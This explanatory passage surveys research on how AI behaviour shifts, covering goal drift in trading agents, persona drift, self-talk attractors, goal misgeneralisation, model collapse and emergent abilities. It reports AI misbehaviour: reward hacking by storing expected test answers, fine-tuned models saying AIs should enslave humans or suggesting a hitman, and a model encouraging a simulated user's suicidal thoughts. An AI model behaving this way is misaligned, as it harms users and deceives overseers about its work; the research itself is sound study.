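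The researchers ran two further tests to find the cause. In one, they replaced the whole first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. In the other, they kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift then increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

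Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 rounds in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. They then gave these models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and asked them to carry on for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Some reasoning models identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to it. In another test, with a longer transcript, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds. Several others invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they already held.

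In these tests, one model took over from another, but neither model's weights changed. The later model behaved differently because it inherited a different context.

Menon and colleagues also edited the standing instructions to ask for low emissions after the agents had spent 15 rounds maximising profit. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, consistently failed to switch because they stayed too close to what they had done before. Copying earlier behaviour explains both this result and the inherited drift. An agent that was gradually developing its own goals would have no obvious reason to adopt GPT-4o mini's.

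### Drifting out of character

A long conversation can also shift the character that a chatbot presents. Researchers can measure this shift as it happens, using a direction in the model's activations that tracks how Assistant-like it currently is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had other AI models play the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of topic.

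All three models stayed close to the Assistant when the conversation was about programming or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. This sometimes led to serious failures, such as Llama encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

How Assistant-like a model's reply is seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, rather than on a small drift from the model's usual character at each turn. The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. A therapy-like conversation gets further from ordinary requests as it goes on, and the model's replies change with it.

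This suggests that a plain question about programming would bring the model most of the way back to its earlier behaviour. The context had changed without any change to the weights, and there was little sign that anything other than the conversation had built up over time.

The researchers could also limit the drift while the model was running. If h is the list of activations at some layer, v is the Assistant direction (with length 1) and τ is a chosen minimum, they replaced h with

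h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v measures how Assistant-like the model currently is. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v when the current value is 2 and changes nothing when it is 7. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, with no loss on the researchers' tests of ability.

### When models talk to each other

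Models can behave strangely in long conversations with copies of themselves. Anthropic described an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them only an open-ended prompt, such as one telling them they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual poetry, and by turn 30 most were exchanging thoughts on cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space representing silence. In a sample of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

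Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations with different beginnings tend to reach, and said that nobody had intentionally trained the model to do this. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, including some that gave it a harmful task. But when the copies could end the conversation at any point, they usually stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began.

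The weights were fixed throughout these conversations. The result still closely fits the suggestion that a model left running will do things nobody put there, because no one intended it and it took a long run to appear. But each copy's output became the other's input, and such a loop can turn a slight tendency into an extreme one. If each message were only 5% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be more than four times as effusive as the first. Random draws changed the details of each conversation, yet most ended in much the same place, so the cause must lie mainly in the weights and this kind of context.

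Other models also have their own typical endings. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), the conversations of any one model started in a similar place and finished in a similar place, as measured by the meaning of their messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the spiritual state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. (The judge that classified the conversations was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

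*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, reports that the most common topic differs between Claude models. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%), "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). The experiments used similar open-ended prompts and the same number of turns, so these differences most likely come from training.

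### Memory that outlasts a conversation

In all these experiments the changes were in the context, so they would disappear if someone started a new conversation. But many products now save notes, such as facts about the user or the state of a project, and add some of them to the context of later conversations. A chatbot with this kind of memory can behave differently after six months of use even though its weights have not changed.

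In the argument from determination, a saved note is another outside input, so deleting it removes its effect. This is much easier than removing something a model learned in training. But a wrong note can mislead the model in every later conversation that includes it. Sinha and colleagues found that, for models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context reduced the harm done by past mistakes. Deleting saved notes might help for the same reason.

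### Systems that learn while they run

The exceptions are systems that update their weights while in use. In test-time training, the software performs a few steps of gradient descent on text the model has just received, such as examples of the task, before the model answers. Some systems discard the new weights after each task, while others keep them. Self-adapting models write their own training examples, which the software then uses to fine-tune them.

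The three-token model shows what difference this makes. Suppose that, after its first training step, a user writes "tick stop" and the software takes one more step of size 1 on that text:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "tock" after "tick" | 0.576 | 0.337 |
| Probability of "stop" after "tick" | 0.212 | 0.485 |
| Loss on the user's text, "tick stop" | 1.551 | 0.724 |
| Loss on the original training text, "tick tock" | 0.551 | 1.088 |

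The model now fits its user better and its original training text worse. The proof that running a model leaves its fit unchanged holds only for fixed weights, so it doesn't apply here. Each update can move the system a little further from what its developers originally trained it to do, and starting a new conversation won't undo this if the software keeps the changes. The system is still following its program, since people wrote the rule for updating the weights. But it is being trained as it runs, so developers would need to keep testing it after release.

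The distinction between weights and temporary state isn't always obvious. Qwen3-Next, one of the models in Sinha and colleagues' single-turn test, has layers that keep a grid of numbers and revise it with every token, much as training revises weights. But the grid starts afresh with each new context, so in a long run it counts as temporary state, like the activations.

### Long-running agents in late 2026

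As of October 2026, commercial chatbots and agents generally have fixed weights, a long context and often some form of saved memory. Test-time training and self-adapting models are still mainly research methods. Companies don't publish every detail of how they run their systems, though, so outsiders can't rule out exceptions. Developers may train the next version on records of past conversations, but this further training takes effect only when they release the new weights.

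Most of the longest-running agents write code, and they can work for hours on a single task. Their context eventually fills up, so the software running the agent shortens or summarises it, and the agent continues from the reduced version. What gets left out can matter a great deal, as Claude Code users found when a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI discussed the safety of such long-running models in a July 2026 post.

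An agent's weights may still change over a run of several months, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Programmers can often avoid this by requesting a specific version of a model. If that version's behaviour then changes, they can look for the cause in its context, its memory or the software around it.

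## Whether repeated training pulls behaviour away from what was intended

Further training changes a model's weights, and in principle this can change its behaviour without limit. The three-token model usually outputs "tock" after "tick", but enough training on "tick stop" would make it almost always output "stop". Developers train a model further because they want it to behave differently, so such a change doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong.

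When training works, it improves the model's score on the training objective, as measured on the training data. It does not directly keep the model's behaviour close to what the developers intended. Their intentions affect the weights only through the data and rewards they choose, which can leave much of the behaviour unspecified or reward the wrong thing.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently,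 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They called this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it happens when an agent gets a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. Their formal version requires that the reward be low and that the agent's path fit the explanation that it is pursuing some goal better than the explanation that it is following a rule without any goal, which excludes an agent that just falls into every pit.

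The agent collected many of the moved coins, but mostly by accident. In a later experiment on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

As in Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, more training on the original levels couldn't have fixed this, but different levels could. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. This is a surprisingly weak signal. If an agent that always runs right picks up half of the moved coins by accident, ignoring the coin lowers its average reward only slightly:

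10 − 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 9.9

A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it wherever it was placed. Small variations in training aren't always enough, though. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area around it.

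Sometimes it isn't clear which goal would be the wrong one. The researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a failure depends on which of the two the developer had intended.

The experiments are now several years old and used game-playing agents, not language models. They showed that an agent can earn full reward in training without learning the intended goal. Training had never distinguished that goal from an easier one that earned the same reward, so the agents hadn't gradually abandoned a goal they once had.

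### Rewards with loopholes

The CoinRun agent learned something other than what was intended even though its reward was correct, whereas in reward hacking the reward itself has a loophole. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a model cheating by exploiting loopholes to maximise its performance during training.

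Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 1 for code that passes a fixed set of tests and 0 for code that fails. A program can pass by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. If the model's attempts to solve the problem pass 40% of the time, they earn an average reward of 0.4, while programs that store the answers always earn 1. Once the model has produced a program of this kind during training, reinforcement learning will tend to make such programs more common.

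Each round of repeated training can pull a model's behaviour further from what its developer intended while bringing it closer to the training objective. The measured reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward will think that training is going well.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Training on a narrow fault can also affect behaviour that the training data never mentions. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, without comment or warning. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen, while the original model rarely did.

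The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, including what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party and what someone who felt bored should do. Some of its answers were malicious. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband could hire a hitman. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

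They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge removed incoherent ones. To find out what mattered in the training data, they also fine-tuned models on other sets:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | 0% misaligned answers |
| Insecure code given as ordinary help | 20% misaligned answers |
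| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example for teaching | No similar misalignment |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | More compliance with harmful requests, but no similar misalignment |

The most informative comparison is with insecure code that the user had asked for, because the code was the same and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. This fits the persona selection model, in which training on an answer strengthens the kind of character who would give it. The insecure-code models still usually refused openly harmful requests, so the training hadn't merely removed their safeguards.

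Stronger models were affected more. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, while such answers were nearly absent in weaker recent models. Asking for answers in the form of Python code also raised the rate in every insecure-code model, including some that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions.

The training data doesn't have to be code. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, then removed this instruction and used the sequences for fine-tuning. The sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had a similar format to the training data. Other groups have got similar results by training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and Taylor, Chua and colleagues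 did so in 2025 with examples of reward hacking.

The misaligned answers might have come from the training developers do after pretraining, which teaches chatbots a lot about good and bad behaviour. To check, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not had this later training. After fine-tuning, it answered every question with code, so they rewrote the questions as parts of a web application. They also removed answers that were harmful only because they contained insecure code. The model trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the one trained on secure code. It gave them even more often than the chat version did in the same test, though the researchers warn that insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to distinguish here.

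The effect isn't specific to one company's training, and it doesn't grow indefinitely. When the researchers trained models on the same insecure code several times, the tendency towards misaligned answers levelled off after the first pass. They also describe work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and in which a small amount of later training on harmless examples notably reduced it.

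Stopping training early would not easily fix the problem. The models trained on insecure code began to differ from the secure-code models in their ability to write insecure code before they differed in misalignment, but that ability kept improving after the misalignment appeared. A developer who stopped before that point would get a model that had only partly learned the task.

The 20% rate comes from a small set of selected questions, and Betley and colleagues say that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The result is still strong evidence that developers can't tell from a description of the training task what fine-tuning will do. The model learned to write insecure code, as its objective required, but its behaviour went wrong in replies to a bored user, which the objective didn't cover.

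### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

This kind of training can leave evidence behind. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning by running both on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to it. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the result:

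δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

They then looked for words that corresponded to δ. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data, even when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

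One test of how much δ reveals had an AI agent based on GPT-5 guess what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With clues from δ and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. Without the clues, it did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. It found the details less often, in 30% of cases with the clues and 1% without.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking all the time. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models they tested also got better at predicting ordinary text.

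Someone who suspects that a model has had narrow training could therefore look for traces of it without knowing what the training was. The method works much less well on the models most people use, because the broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also removed most of the trace, though the models sometimes learned the intended material less well.

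Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models that went through ordinary, varied training. This is also relevant to emergent misalignment, since six of their 33 models had been trained to show it. The insecure-code experiments show what narrow fine-tuning can do, but a developer who mixes many kinds of data might see a much weaker effect.

### Training on a model's own output

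"Trained again and again" can also describe, more literally, a series of models that each learn from text written by the one before. This could happen by accident as AI-written text fills the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that this kind of training makes models worse. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in the original distribution. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and usually much less variety.

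*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. Roll a fair die ten times, then reweight it so that each face is as likely as it was in those ten rolls. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2. A value with probability q is missing from a sample of M with probability

(1 − q)ᴹ

so a given face is missing from ten rolls about 16% of the time, and at least one of the six is missing about 73% of the time. Rare values go first. In a sample of 100, a word with a probability of 5% has a 0.6% chance of disappearing, and a word with a probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance.

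We can repeat the procedure, each time rolling the latest die ten times and reweighting it. We measure the remaining variety by the chance that two rolls of the die show different faces, which is 5/6 for a fair die. Rolling the reweighted die is equivalent to picking one of the ten sampled rolls at random. Two picks land on different sampled rolls 9 times in 10, and those rolls show different faces as often, on average, as any two rolls of the previous die. Each reweighting multiplies the average variety by 0.9. If we instead keep all the earlier rolls and add ten new ones each time, the j-th reweighting multiplies it by 1 − 1/(10j²), which quickly approaches 1.

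| Number of reweightings | Average variety using only the newest ten rolls | Average variety using all rolls so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.70 |

If the die is repeatedly refitted using only the newest rolls, it almost certainly ends up showing a single face forever. Most of the variety survives if every roll is kept, since the original rolls stay in the data and any face that came up in them keeps some probability.

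Language models also make other errors, because they can't represent every distribution exactly and training doesn't find the best possible weights. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. The later generations could still do part of the task but made more errors. Given a passage about medieval church building, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

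In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the earlier data prevents the decline. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier data, the loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. A larger set of purely synthetic stories only slowed the rise, so the amount of data didn't explain the difference. Dohmatob and colleagues had proved, for a simple kind of linear model, that the error keeps growing if new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the argument to prove that the error stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulate.

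Keeping the original data prevents total collapse, but some harm can remain. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. The die's variety likewise settles at about 0.70 and never returns to 0.83.

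The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows forever. They argue that the most dramatic predictions are unrealistic because developers don't throw away all their old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. That conclusion seems right. It also doesn't support the idea that a model could gain abilities just by training on its own writing. Without some outside check on what the model writes, this process mostly loses information.

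### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, but with an outside check. When software does the checking, by comparing answers with known solutions or running tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has made models much better at reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

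They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A high pass@1 means that the model is reliable, and a high pass@256 means that it can solve many different problems if someone gives it enough tries. Training can raise one and lower the other, as in this invented example with two problems:

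| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the models before this training) overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

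Lucky guesses could explain this, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They conclude that the training made good solutions more likely but didn't create new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

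Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that sharpening can itself create an ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If training raises that to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem goes from

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024 to 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The experiments used invented systems of algebra so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were trained only on single operations, then given problems with two to five operations. After training, the models could solve some problems that they couldn't solve before, and a model's success rate on a long problem closely followed the product of its success rates on the individual steps.

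Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how low a model's chance of success must be before a problem is considered beyond it. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.023, because below that, 128 attempts would often produce no solution. But a base model with a chance of 0.0024 would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues, who sometimes allowed that many attempts, would probably say that the model already had the ability.

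That answer is less convincing for longer problems. If a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would need almost 29 billion attempts on average to solve it. A trained model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed on more than a third of its attempts. The solution was always possible for the base model, but only in the sense that a model picking tokens at random can prove every theorem with a proof short enough to fit in its context.

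Examining models' internal activations hasn't settled the question. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with a billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its activations. The classifiers worked about equally well at every stage, which suggests that the model's internal representation of a mistake hadn't changed. However, its activations at the final answer had clearly changed.

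This supports sharpening, but only for one small model. The first stage they examined came after 200 training steps, so they couldn't have seen any earlier change. Unlike Yue and colleagues, they found that pass@256 rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three of the 128 problems tested.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) suggests the opposite. It identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and interprets them as newly formed. They may be, but a feature can also be inactive because the model already has the means to compute it and isn't yet using them.

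Researchers agree more about where reinforcement learning stops working. The reward multiplies the update to the weights, so if every answer to a problem earns zero, the model learns nothing from that problem. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the training sharpens abilities a model already has and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what it can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reports evidence that models learn to combine skills from pretraining, but it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

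That edge can move, because a model that has become reliable at five-step problems will sometimes solve ten-step ones, which then earn rewards too. Repeated training could in this way take a model far beyond what its base version would ever do in practice. Yue and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model. The case for new abilities is therefore stronger than their results alone suggest, at least if "new" means new combinations of existing skills.

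Such training can also make a model lose some of its abilities. Wang and colleagues found that particular skills got worse while the average reward improved. If training raises the success rate on nine problems from 50% to 80% and lowers it on a tenth from 50% to 0%, the average rises from 50% to 72%. This is an improvement under the training objective, even if the developers cared most about the tenth problem.

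## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Larger models often have abilities that smaller models of the same design lack. Many AI researchers call such an ability "emergent" when it could not be predicted from the smaller models' performance. This usage compares models of different sizes, whereas weak emergence concerns a single system.

### The definition and the first evidence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that such an ability could not have been predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of test scores against model size, the scores stay close to chance up to some threshold size and then rise well above chance.

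The usual example is adding three-digit numbers. The current version of Berti and colleagues' survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, gives the figures Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Between the two smaller models, the score rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size. At that rate, the largest model would have scored about 32%.

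Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases from published results, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Weights when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully on a test of common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
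| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The last case shows that people could badly misjudge the effect of size. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test when its prompt contained one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which is about three times as large, later succeeded without that change.

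But the sizes in the table aren't fixed thresholds, and Wei and colleagues never claimed they were. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this.

### Gradual progress behind a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole five-token answer right with probability p⁵, by the same arithmetic as for errors in a long task.

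| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

A model family that improves steadily on single tokens will therefore seem to acquire the ability suddenly if researchers count only perfect answers. If they count wrong tokens instead, the improvement looks steady.

The same reasoning accounts well for the addition figures. If each of three digits is right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for whole answers correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% for single digits. The single-digit score rises by about 19 points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and about 13 points per doubling after that. Digit by digit, then, progress slowed slightly just where the score for whole answers took off. (This is only a rough check, because a model's errors aren't really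 independent and its tokens don't always match digits.)

Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.2 gets all five tokens right in about one of every 3,125 answers, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 97% of the time. Researchers could easily conclude that it had no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, the largest with 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the outputs by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump as the models grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest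 model scored above chance on exact match.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined claims based on BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks contributed by many researchers. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and one that gave a point only if the model assigned its highest probability to the right option. With about 40 scores and about 10 model families, there are around 88,000 combinations of task, score and family, so some should show a jump by chance.

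Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained simple networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. They got a similar jump in handwritten digit recognition when they gave a network credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

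These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer was more sceptical in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying there was no evidence that the whole is "greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments can't settle whether it is, because a smooth rise in correct tokens doesn't show how a network produces them.

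### Jumps under smoother scores

One reply is that people may care about complete success rather than partial success. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one token away but wrong by 7,000. Similarly, a program for breaking into a computer is of little use to an attacker if it is 95% correct but doesn't run.

This is a good reason to keep measuring exact success, but it doesn't make the success unpredictable. If exact match follows p⁵, someone who measures p in small models can forecast when the score will rise. The survey also objects that a rise from under 10% to almost 100% is still a large jump, even if a logarithmic scale makes it look smooth. That is true, and it is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, since their formula predicts a steep rise.

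A jump under a score that gives partial credit would be a more serious problem for them. The survey lists several, including one in French-to-English translation. That example is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured it with BLEU, a score based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU also changes sharply. For instance, a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence to match.

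Multiple-choice tests give better evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability that models gave to the right option on two large sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and another in Chinese. That probability can rise by any amount, however small, yet it stayed at the level of guessing until the models reached a certain point in training. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

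Du and colleagues also explain why one of the smoother scores can mislead. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Compare two models that know nothing about a question with four options:

- One picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 1. Its average Brier score is 1.5.
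- The other gives every option a probability of 0.25. Its Brier score is 0.75.

The second model scores much better although it contains no more knowledge than the first. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that jumps disappeared in Google's LaMDA models. Part of that smooth improvement could have come from less overconfidence rather than more knowledge, although nobody has shown this.

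### The in-context learning explanation

Larger models may also seem to acquire many abilities when they have only become better at learning from examples in the prompt. Sheng Lu and colleagues argued this in 2023. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. It aimed to separate the effects of examples in the prompt from those of instruction tuning and of prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

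Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the two tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models' apparent reasoning depended on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improved their scores without giving them real reasoning ability.

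Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made these findings less relevant. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A high score doesn't show where an ability comes from, so it can't refute the study's account of the models it tested. But people now routinely give chatbots problems of this kind without any examples and get correct answers, so the claim that models can do little without examples is out of date.

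The explanation is also incomplete because in-context learning itself depends on size: small models are worse than large ones at learning from a prompt. If in-context learning explained every other jump, researchers would have one jump to explain instead of dozens, and would still need to find out whether that one was sudden.

### Loss as a measure of progress

The number of weights is a crude measure of how much a model has learned. A LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, trained on more text that was better filtered, did better on MMLU than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Du and colleagues therefore compared models by their pretraining loss.

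Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. The researchers confirmed this by training 28 smaller models from scratch.

On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematics problems in the two languages, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have.

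Their graphs show scores climbing gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends but has no vertical step. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training data and way of splitting text into tokens. Loss also doesn't fully determine a model's abilities. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities when the type of input changed.

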